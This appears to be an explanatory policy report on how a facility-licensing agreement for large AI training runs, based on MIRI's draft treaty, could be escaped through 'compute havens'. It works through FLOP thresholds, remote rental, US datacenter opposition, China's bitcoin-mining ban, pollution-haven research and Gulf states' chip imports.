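# Unlicensed AI training in states outside a facility-licensing agreement

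## What a licensing agreement controls and what it leaves outside

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. For the most capable models, this takes so much computation that only large datacenters can do it, and several proposals for governing AI rely on that fact. Under a facility-licensing agreement, participating states (members) would allow large training runs only in licensed datacenters, and only after an authority had approved each run. Other states (non-members) would not be bound by these rules. A *compute haven* is a non-member where large runs can proceed without a license or an approval. The *host state* is the state where a datacenter is located, regardless of who owns or uses it.

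### Why governments can regulate training compute

"Compute", the usual short word for computing power, is one of three technical inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy and send across a border. Computing hardware is a physical product, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rest their case for regulating it on four properties. Outsiders can detect a large run, because it often needs thousands of specialized chips in one large building that draws a great deal of power. A seller can withhold a chip from a buyer. Regulators can count chips and measure how much work they do. And very few firms make them: Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only ASML builds, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a draft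 agreement. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organization that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI.)

This reasoning applies only to large training runs. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need little compute, and that better algorithms and hardware make any compute limit less effective over time. They recommend against regulating small-scale computing. They also expect controls to create incentives for evasion, a general problem that includes training in non-member states.

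An *AI chip* is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. United States export rules measure a chip's power by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840, or about 16,000.

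### One training run and two permissions

A licensing agreement controls AI training through two permissions. A *facility license* allows a datacenter to hold and run a large stock of AI chips. A *run approval* is what a developer needs before starting each training run above a set size. Both are different from an *export license*, which a government grants to let a seller ship controlled goods to a given buyer or country.

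*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI Technical Governance Team, November 2025) contains a full draft agreement that shows how both permissions might operate. Its closest equivalent to a facility license is a member's duty to declare its larger chip clusters and open them to monitoring.

Suppose a company in a member state wants to train a language model with 42 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) on 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs 6 × 42 billion × 2 trillion, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their rated speed. If 500 H100s reach 40% of that speed, the run takes 29 days.

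Under the draft agreement, a company that wants to train a model on a cluster of 500 H100s must first house the cluster in a declared facility. The member state has to enter the facility in a register that lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them, and has to update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors must have physical access. To bring in more chips, the operator must give the agreement's technical authority 14 days' notice and get its approval for the transfer. These rules apply to the facility and its hardware, whatever the chips are computing. An operator that has met them may run existing models but may not yet start the company's training run.

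Before a training run above the approval threshold, the authority must receive a report with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Each of them can refuse or demand changes, and training may begin only with written approval. During training, the authority can ask for saved copies of the unfinished model, and it can order a pause if monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behavior. Runs below the threshold are exempt from this whole procedure.

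### The terms of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set the thresholds as follows. The times are arithmetic from the H100's rated speed, again at 40%.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval | 18 days at the limit | 7 hours at the limit |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, written approval, monitoring | 5 years at the upper limit | 29 days at the upper limit |
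| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | Over 5 years | Over 29 days |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition | Over 6 months | Over 3 days |

The last row covers models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 of them using more than 10^24 FLOP each. They had released the weights (the numbers learned in training) of many, so nobody could recall those models. Members could still prevent large modifications.

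To support the thresholds, the chip rule requires any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, called a covered cluster, to move into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement's start. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building are a covered cluster. Chips in different places count together if a fast enough connection joins them or they work on the same task, since otherwise an owner could avoid the rule by spreading a cluster over several rooms. Smaller sets may stay where they are. The drafters accept this because, as the 16-H100 column shows, training a new model past the 10^24 limit on the largest unmonitored cluster would take more than five years, and a prohibited modification of an existing model would take more than six months.

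These numbers are an opening proposal that negotiators could change. The drafters deliberately set them low to leave a margin, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen roughly threefold a year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to reach now would take about 10^23 in two years. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal under the proposal. Because training methods keep improving, the draft also restricts research into better ones. Researchers in a non-member state could continue this research, and each improvement would lower the number of chips that a compute haven needs.

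The MIRI draft proposes halting progress at the frontier for as long as it takes to make superhuman AI safe, potentially for decades. Apart from special exemptions, developers could not apply to train beyond 10^24 FLOP. An agreement that licenses frontier runs would instead begin scrutiny at its threshold. *CERTIFIED SAFE* (2024) describes such a scheme for the United States alone, modeled on how aviation regulators certify new types of aircraft. Before training a model above some large threshold, a firm would need a Training Authorization. It would have to submit the model's details, a timeline and estimates of how capabilities will develop, and show that agreed safety and security measures are in place. The regulator would monitor the training and then judge the finished model against a list of requirements before anyone could deploy it.

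A halt gives developers more reason to move to states outside the agreement than licensing does, because a halt bars them from all frontier training, while licensing subjects them to delay, disclosure and the risk of refusal. The threshold also determines how small a haven can be and still do damage. A thousand H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in a month. Exceeding a 10^26 FLOP limit in the same time would take about 100,000 H100s, and far fewer places could hold that many.

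### Where policy stood in December 2026

No agreement of either kind existed in December 2026. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose is missing, and they offer a series of smaller steps toward it.

The United States, whose membership any such agreement would need, had no mandatory domestic licensing of AI development. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section states that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section as the legal basis for a mandatory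 scheme, but Congress could still create one. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made review before release compulsory. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still called the result a "de facto" licensing system, and noted that the framework was not yet public in October. Even on that reading, the framework concerns the release of finished models, whereas a run approval comes before training.

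In September the president and several large AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two stronger measures that were before Congress. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold federal charters, as banks do, but her proposal was an outline and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).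 Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but with a Republican president in office, Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain. All of these measures are domestic and would not bind a datacenter operator in another country.

### How training leaves the agreement

A member's obligations extend only as far as its jurisdiction. Under the MIRI draft, each member must declare clusters of chips within its jurisdiction, and the limits on training apply to the member itself and to any entity within its jurisdiction. Because the chips and the developer can be in different countries, training can escape these controls in three ways, which call for different responses.

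A company from a member state can train outside the facility rules by building a datacenter in a non-member state and shipping in its chips. The company arguably remains within the member's jurisdiction, since its headquarters, staff, investors and most of its customers are still there. That is harder to argue for a subsidiary formed under the host state's law. Building a datacenter is also slow and visible, and it requires a large shipment of chips that an exporting member can refuse to license.

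A developer can **rent abroad**, using a network to train on chips in somebody else's datacenter. This is called *remote access*. The datacenter's owner might be a cloud company in the host state that bought the chips lawfully years earlier, and it may not know what the customer is training. No chip has to cross a border for the training run, so export licensing would not stop it. Chinese developers have already rented computing power in overseas datacenters on chips that United States export controls keep them from buying, and on 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce issued an interim rule to address the practice, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

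A **non-member may also train for itself**, because its government or a domestic company wants the model and has the chips. Members then have no parent company in a member state to fine and no foreign customer to cut off. They can still restrict the supply of chips, offer the state incentives or threaten it with penalties, or take direct action against the cluster. The draft has provisions for incentives and penalties, and other designs would certify whole jurisdictions and restrict trade with those that fail. How soon this would matter depends on who has joined. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next actor would need a couple of years. These rough judgments from 2025 cover only the time needed to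 reach the frontier as it stood then, not the time from there to superintelligence.

A hidden site inside a member state can also produce an unapproved model, but the agreement covers that site, and running it is a breach. Once the member's authorities suspect something, they can demand sales records, question the technicians who build datacenters and send in the police, and other members can ask for an inspection at short notice. The difficulty is finding the chips. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate those of around 10,000, which leaves domestic investigators to find the smaller ones. Domestic investigators would also have to find any owner who splits a large stock of chips into many sets of fewer than 16 and secretly trains across them. In a compute haven, by contrast, inspectors have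 no right to enter a datacenter, even if everyone knows where it is and what it is for.

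## Judging whether training would move abroad

A non-member's lack of inspectors matters only if developers go there to train. Building a datacenter abroad takes years, while renting chips that are already running can take weeks, so a forecaster should estimate the two separately. In either case, moving is worthwhile for the developer if p × V is greater than C, where V is the value of escaping the rules, p is the chance that the run finishes and the developer can then use or sell the model, and C is the extra cost of working abroad, including delays and likely penalties.

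V is much larger under a halt like the one in the MIRI draft than under a scheme that approves most runs, because under a halt V includes the whole value of a frontier model. A halt probably also lowers p, because members that forbid such a model would have reason to keep it out of their markets.

### Why training can sit far from its users

During training, the chips exchange results after every small step, so they need very fast connections to one another but almost no connection to the outside world. The example run in the previous section, which trains a model with 42 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text, needs roughly 8 terabytes of data. A 10-gigabit link would deliver that in about two hours. The finished weights, at two bytes per parameter, come to 84 gigabytes and would travel back in just over a minute.

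Running a finished model to answer requests is called *inference*, and distance delays the answers. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a request to a datacenter 10,000 kilometers away takes at least a tenth of a second to go there and back. Someone who waits a minute for a long answer will not notice, but the delay matters more in a spoken conversation or when software calls the model dozens of times in a row. Laws on where companies may store data also tie some inference to particular countries. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) lists these laws, along with reliability and shorter delays for distant customers, among the reasons American companies build abroad.

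A developer could therefore train in a compute haven and serve its customers from datacenters at home. Newer training methods do not change this much. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, involves a great deal of inference, but no customer is waiting for the output. The main commercial argument against a remote site is that its owner has fewer ways to earn back the investment after the run, whereas an owner near a large market can switch its chips to serving users.

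### What a developer weighs

In early 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that cloud companies ordinarily go where power is cheap, infrastructure hurdles are low and governments offer incentives. Yet over half of the world's AI datacenter capacity was in the United States at that time, and more than three-quarters was in the United States and 18 close partners. Many other countries had cheaper electricity, so other considerations must have outweighed the price of power.

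**Time to get power** is probably the most important of them. A large site may wait years for a grid connection, new transmission lines or its own power plant, and if it opens a year late, the developer's competitors may already have released better models. Some places can build quickly. CSIS cites projections that Malaysia's datacenter capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027.

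**Capital** comes mostly from a few very large companies and their lenders. UBS economists expect the largest technology companies to spend up to $1.8 trillion on AI in 2027, mostly on datacenters, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Lenders to a project in a haven would have to accept the risk that members might cut off its chips, spare parts or customers. A government or a secretive developer with its own money would not have to persuade lenders to take that risk.

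**Staff** are a smaller obstacle to moving abroad. Technicians must live near the site to replace failed parts, but researchers can start and supervise a run over a network, so they need not emigrate. If they stay in a member state, though, they remain subject to its courts.

**Security of the weights** is harder. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train fits on a few disks, and whoever controls the building can try to copy it. CSIS describes a January 2025 US rule that let American companies earn a general authorization to deploy chips in many countries if they met 19 requirements. The strictest covered the protection of weights, including limits on the rate of data access. A developer that trains in a haven to avoid oversight would have to provide such protection itself, possibly against the host's own intelligence service.

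**Legal and physical risks** remain after the datacenter is built. A host government can raise taxes, seize equipment or join the agreement halfway through a training run. Datacenters are also large, fixed targets, as the strikes on sites in the United Arab Emirates showed. A company that rents a datacenter for a few months risks far less than one that builds its own, because it can leave when the contract ends.

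### How much cheap electricity is worth

A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours (1 GW × 8,760 hours). If power costs 4 cents less per kilowatt-hour abroad, the developer saves about $350 million a year. The 4-cent difference is an assumption, and a generous one for developers that already have cheap power. A site that ran at 80% of its capacity would save $280 million.

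The cost of the site is much larger. In 2025, OpenAI said its Stargate program would spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of capacity, or $50 billion per gigawatt. That August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave investors a range of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. CSIS's estimate of about $1.25 billion for 50,000 H100 equivalents, or $25,000 each, allows a rough check. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including the server and cooling, a gigawatt supports about 710,000 chips, which cost roughly $18 billion. That figure excludes networks, buildings and power equipment, and newer chips cost more per kilowatt.

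At $50 billion, the annual saving on electricity is 0.7% of the investment. It can disappear in two ways:

- If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, the owner loses $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. Thirteen days with finished equipment standing idle cost as much as cheap power saves in a year.
- If lenders charge 0.7 percentage points more interest because the host is risky, and they finance the whole site, the extra interest also comes to $350 million a year.

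A developer that has not yet bought its chips loses less from a delay, although it still gives up revenue and its lead over competitors. In either case, price alone is a weak motive for moving a frontier datacenter. A developer has a much stronger motive to move to a place that can connect the site a year earlier, or that allows a training run that member states forbid.

Electricity prices matter even less for the small clusters that would already breach a strict agreement. A thousand H100s, enough to pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, draw around 1.4 megawatts. Paying four cents less per kilowatt-hour would save their owner about $490,000 a year on chips worth $25 million. Forecasters who look for havens only where electricity is cheapest would overlook many places that could host such a cluster.

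### Local opposition in the United States

In 2026, local opposition to datacenters gave American developers another reason to look abroad, unrelated to AI licensing. Residents objected to datacenters because of electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland, and they began to win limits on development. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on 3 November and favored limits in 40 of them. The results included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. By 20 November, voters had favored limits in 53 of the 54 measures decided, according to IBTimes UK, citing the election reference site Ballotpedia.

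These figures overstate the obstacle in some respects. Measures reach the ballot where opponents have organized, so the towns that voted are not representative of the country. Nine of the 40 results on 3 November were non-binding, and many of the rest are narrow. According to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, several apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts or for a period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A 25-megawatt datacenter could hold about 18,000 H100s, which could exceed the MIRI limit in less than two days. Local rules about land and power therefore do little to restrict training at the scale a strict agreement would prohibit.

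National polls are nevertheless consistent with the votes. WFTV reports that about three-quarters of midterm voters in the AP Voter Poll opposed a new datacenter in their community. In July, AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute surveyed 3,424 adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that most respondents in both parties supported limiting the number of new datacenters, and the Associated Press puts the overall figure at about six in ten. In a poll covered by Reuters (2026) in June, 57% opposed a datacenter in their own community. The share varies with the wording and the people surveyed, but each poll found that a majority opposed new datacenters or wanted to limit them.

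State and local officials also restricted data centers without a ballot vote. New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new facilities, the governor of Texas froze several projects until they pass an audit, and more than 530 counties and municipalities had restrictions or bans, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites the climate outlet Heatmap's count of more than $260 billion in projects canceled by October. Sunnucks' *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centers. A delayed project may still go ahead on the same site.

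Many of the displaced projects will probably stay in the country. The economist Enrico Moretti, quoted in the World Journal's *數據中心建設受阻 科技巨頭尋求海外布局 甚至探索太空數據中心*, thinks a company that cannot build in one jurisdiction will choose another. Some places still want the business. Google announced a $17 billion investment in Wyoming, and the cloud company Lambda announced a one-gigawatt campus in Alabama, according to RealClearPolitics' *Will Red States Become the New Silicon Valleys?* (2026). On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed their town to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a datacenter already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

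Some datacenter investment is leaving the United States. Google announced a campus in Malaysia the day after the midterms. Sunnucks puts its value at $15 billion, and RealClearPolitics' column puts it at "more than $10 billion". Sherlock (2026) reports in *As U.S. voters reject data centers, tech companies look to Spain* that American companies are also turning north-eastern Spain into a datacenter hub. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic gives reducing "concentration risks" in the United States as a reason to build elsewhere. One consultant Sunnucks interviewed expects training sites to move abroad more readily than sites that serve American users, and names Malaysia, India, Canada and Mexico as candidates. Another calls the movement "diversification, not an exodus", because the capital, chips and customers remain American. Both are outside observers with no datacenters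 of their own. Companies may also face restrictions abroad, since Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, finds moratoriums in numerous jurisdictions around the world. President Trump has also threatened to tax American companies that build overseas.

None of these projects is an attempt to escape AI oversight, so they cannot show how developers would respond to a licensing agreement. But chips that American companies install in Malaysia because Ohio refused them will still be there if Malaysia later declines to join the agreement, and a developer could then rent them without building anything.

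### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a sudden prohibition on a kind of computing that uses a lot of electricity. Miners use specialized computers to guess numbers until one meets a set condition. The first miner to find such a number adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record and receives new coins. Mining can take place anywhere with electricity and a modest internet connection. The *hash rate* is the number of guesses all miners make per second, so a country's share of it measures its share of the industry.

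China dominated Bitcoin mining because it had cheap coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and surplus hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan. On 21 May 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown. Provincial governments ordered mines to close over the following weeks, and national agencies outlawed mining in September. The worldwide hash rate, which measures the computing power used for mining, roughly halved between May and early July, then recovered by the end of the year.

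The Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge estimates each country's share from the internet addresses of miners in cooperating mining pools.

| Share of world hash rate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

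Most of the change in the August column comes from China's 46% dropping out of the total, not from machines moving abroad within four months. Even if no machine had moved, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to 31%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 15%. January 2022 is a better guide, because the total had by then passed its April 2021 level. The American share of this larger total had more than doubled, so the capacity running in the United States had too. Some of that increase was new equipment, which Cambridge's data cannot separate from machines that came out of China.

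China's measured share of the world's mining was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3% in September. Miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. Cambridge attributes the jump to many miners who had never stopped, but had hidden their location behind foreign internet addresses and later became less careful. China had failed to eliminate mining on its own territory, despite its wide surveillance powers and the electricity use that makes mining detectable. Some of the mining that seemed to have moved abroad had been concealed in China, and an agreement that counts only declared facilities could likewise mistake hidden training for training that has moved.

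Kazakhstan shows how quickly a host country can change its policy. It went from being a refuge for cryptocurrency miners to regulating them in less than two years, with no treaty requiring it to. It borders China and had cheap coal power, and many miners shipped their machines there. Electricity demand grew by about 8% in 2021, compared with the usual 1% or 2%, and by autumn the country had shortages and outages. The grid operator began to ration power to miners and in late January 2022 cut off registered mines altogether. A tax on the electricity they used took effect that month, and a 2023 law required miners to hold licenses and largely confined them to surplus power.

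AI training would be harder to move abroad than cryptocurrency mining was in several ways. Miners already owned their machines, which were small, air-cooled and able to work independently, so they could ship them in a container and plug them in wherever there was a shed and a power line. A frontier training cluster needs liquid cooling, dense networks between chips and a purpose-built site. No foreign government tried to stop mining machines from leaving China, whereas AI chips are subject to export licensing, and under the MIRI draft an operator could not move chips out of a declared facility without approval. Miners could also sell their coins to anyone, while an AI company would need customers willing to use an unlawful model.

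Miners also had better destinations than AI developers would have. The largest recipient was the United States, a rich country with legal mining, secure property rights and deep capital markets. If an agreement included both the United States and China, developers who fled it would have to choose among the remaining countries.

The mining precedent applies better to small clusters. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers of about 130 kilograms each, which together weigh about 16 tonnes and would fit in one cargo aircraft. Such a flight would most likely happen before the agreement takes effect, while negotiations continue and owners can still export lawfully. China's share of mining had already fallen by nearly 30 percentage points in the 19 months before the crackdown, although at least some of that drop came from growth elsewhere.

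### What research on pollution havens adds

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the similar question of whether strict environmental rules drive factories to countries with laxer ones. Early studies mostly found little effect, but they compared industries at a single moment. This can hide the effect, because an industry that has already sent its dirtiest work abroad will report low compliance costs at home.

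Later studies followed changes over time and found a real but moderate response. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined United States trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For an average industry, regulation accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) studied American multinationals after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act. Regulated companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. The heavily regulated ones did not favor developing countries, apparently because companies expanding abroad still wanted reliable courts, suppliers and infrastructure.

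Averages hide large differences between industries. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier note that many of the most polluting industries, such as cement, are expensive to move or must stay near their customers. Industries that can relocate easily, such as battery recycling, respond more strongly to regulation. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, battery recycling shifted to Mexico. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found worse birth outcomes near the Mexican plants.

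Training resembles a footloose industry in that its product costs almost nothing to ship. But its dependence on chips makes it less mobile, since one country's companies design most of them and a few governments can restrict their export. The pollution studies suggest that a scheme that approves most runs after some delay would cause a modest shift, mainly in where new datacenters are built and mostly toward countries that are already attractive. The studies are of little use for predicting the effects of a halt, because the multinationals in Hanna's data could comply and keep producing at home at a higher cost, whereas a developer under a halt would have to go abroad or give up the model. Even a few departures would then matter more than they do for pollution, because emissions add up gradually across many factories, while a single completed run can produce a model that anyone with the weights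 can copy.

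## Energy-rich states that court datacenters

A developer can complete a forbidden training run only where power, chips and a suitable building are available. Several energy-rich governments are spending heavily to acquire all three, especially those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. They want an AI industry, and nothing suggests that they set out to become compute havens. No licensing agreement exists, so nobody knows whether they would join one.

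A state that hosts chips gains power over how people use them. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, argues that governments can enforce AI rules most easily against equipment on their own soil, because enforcement abroad is difficult and other states may contest it. A host can also use this power to keep other countries' rules out. The paper includes a census of where six large cloud companies rented out AI chips in October 2023. The UAE had three cloud regions (groups of linked datacenters) and Qatar had two, but none offered any of the five Nvidia chips counted. Saudi Arabia had one region that offered the V100, a chip from 2017. The census left out private clusters, so these states may have had some newer chips, but almost all of the Gulf's AI capacity dates from after that count.

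### Questions to ask about each host

An assessor can compare possible hosts by asking the same things about each one:

- How much power do its datacenters use now, and how much capacity has it only announced?
- How many AI chips have arrived?
- Who owns the buildings and the chips, and who operates them?
- Who supplies the chips, and which government can stop deliveries?
- Does any domestic law restrict training?
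- What does the state want in return for hosting?

Announcements are easy to find, export approvals are somewhat harder, and delivery figures are the hardest. Converting power capacity into a number of chips helps to check one against another. The GB300, an Nvidia chip from 2025, needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a gigawatt would supply about 500,000 of them.

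In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* capped each company at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. On 23 November 2026 the department announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 are for datacenters owned by American companies, and the rest are for QAI, a state-owned AI company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 chips a year, with 400,000 of them going to American companies that operate there.

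| Buyer | Chips | Power needed at 2 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE | 35,000 | 70 MW |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 35,000 | 70 MW |
| QAI, Qatar | About 100,000 | 200 MW |
| American-owned datacenters in Qatar | Up to 200,000 | 400 MW |
| All buyers in the UAE, preliminary agreement | Up to 500,000 a year | 1 GW more each year |

The Qatari rows assume chips that draw as much power as the GB300. All the figures are upper limits, and a buyer may take fewer chips or receive them years later.

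Domestic law is rarely a reassuring safeguard. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in their sample required developers to evaluate their models, a far weaker requirement than obtaining approval before training. The three Gulf states have governed AI mainly through strategies, ethical principles and guidelines. The strictest rules on the chips in their datacenters come from American export approvals.

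### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned 5-gigawatt group of datacenters on about 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

In The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the consultant Andrea Zanon compares the plan with the country's electricity use. The UAE consumed about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, and datacenters used about 3 of those. Running all year, Stargate UAE's gigawatt would use nearly three times as much as all those datacenters. The full campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of national consumption. The UAE has no such surplus, so state companies are building new plants. One project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a gigawatt day and night from 2027. Another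 is a 1-gigawatt gas plant for datacenters. Zanon thinks the UAE's main advantage is that state-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together.

Far less capacity is close to operation. An executive of Khazna, G42's datacenter subsidiary, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that by August 2026 builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt datacenter buildings and were installing equipment. He expected to hand them over to customers before the end of the year. Zanon wrote in late October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and that everything beyond it was still only planned. A cautious assessor would therefore count 200 megawatts as nearly ready, another 800 as under construction, and the remaining 4 gigawatts as only planned.

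The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) that the first chips had arrived in May, but did not say how many. Chavez puts the first gigawatt at around 100,000 GB300s. At 2 kilowatts each, these would use only 200 megawatts, so the figure fits the two nearly finished buildings better than the full gigawatt.

**The July 2026 rule.** American policy on these chips changed on 10 July, when the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took effect. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners to which exporters can ship many controlled goods without a license. AI chips still need an export license, but the rule exempts three sets of buyers:

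- Government agencies of the UAE, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. The exemption has no end date, but it does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, still needs licenses, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, intends to review its applications favorably. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. Every company on the list remains subject to separate American controls on particular uses and users of the chips.

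To keep their exemption after April, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or apply again. The rule does not define an American company. June Park, a political economist interviewed by the business news service EnterpriseAM, says becoming one could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring. If the exemption expired, G42 would need a license for each new purchase, but the rule would not require it to return the chips it already had.

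The exemption for government agencies could matter more to a licensing agreement than the April deadline. An Emirati ministry that wanted to train a model could import chips without US approval of the purchase, and would never have to renew its permission.

The American conditions on Emirati chip purchases are mainly meant to keep the chips away from China. Chavez expected them to ban Chinese technology and personnel, and to require usage logs, audits and access for American inspectors. Officials have not published the full terms. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) mentions a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards under joint American and Emirati oversight. None of the known conditions limits the size of a training run.

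**Ownership and operation.** G42 pays for and owns the Stargate UAE buildings, while American companies are expected to run the computing systems. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, controls G42. A request to host a sensitive training run would therefore reach the government and the buildings' owner at the same time.

G42's older deal with Microsoft has tighter terms. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. They also signed an agreement, negotiated with input from both governments, that commits G42 to follow American export law and to maintain safeguards against diversion. Microsoft runs its own cloud systems inside G42's buildings, a joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter, and disputes go to arbitration in London. Chavez notes that these terms seem to cover only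 the systems Microsoft operates. Stargate UAE had no comparable contract when he wrote in October 2025.

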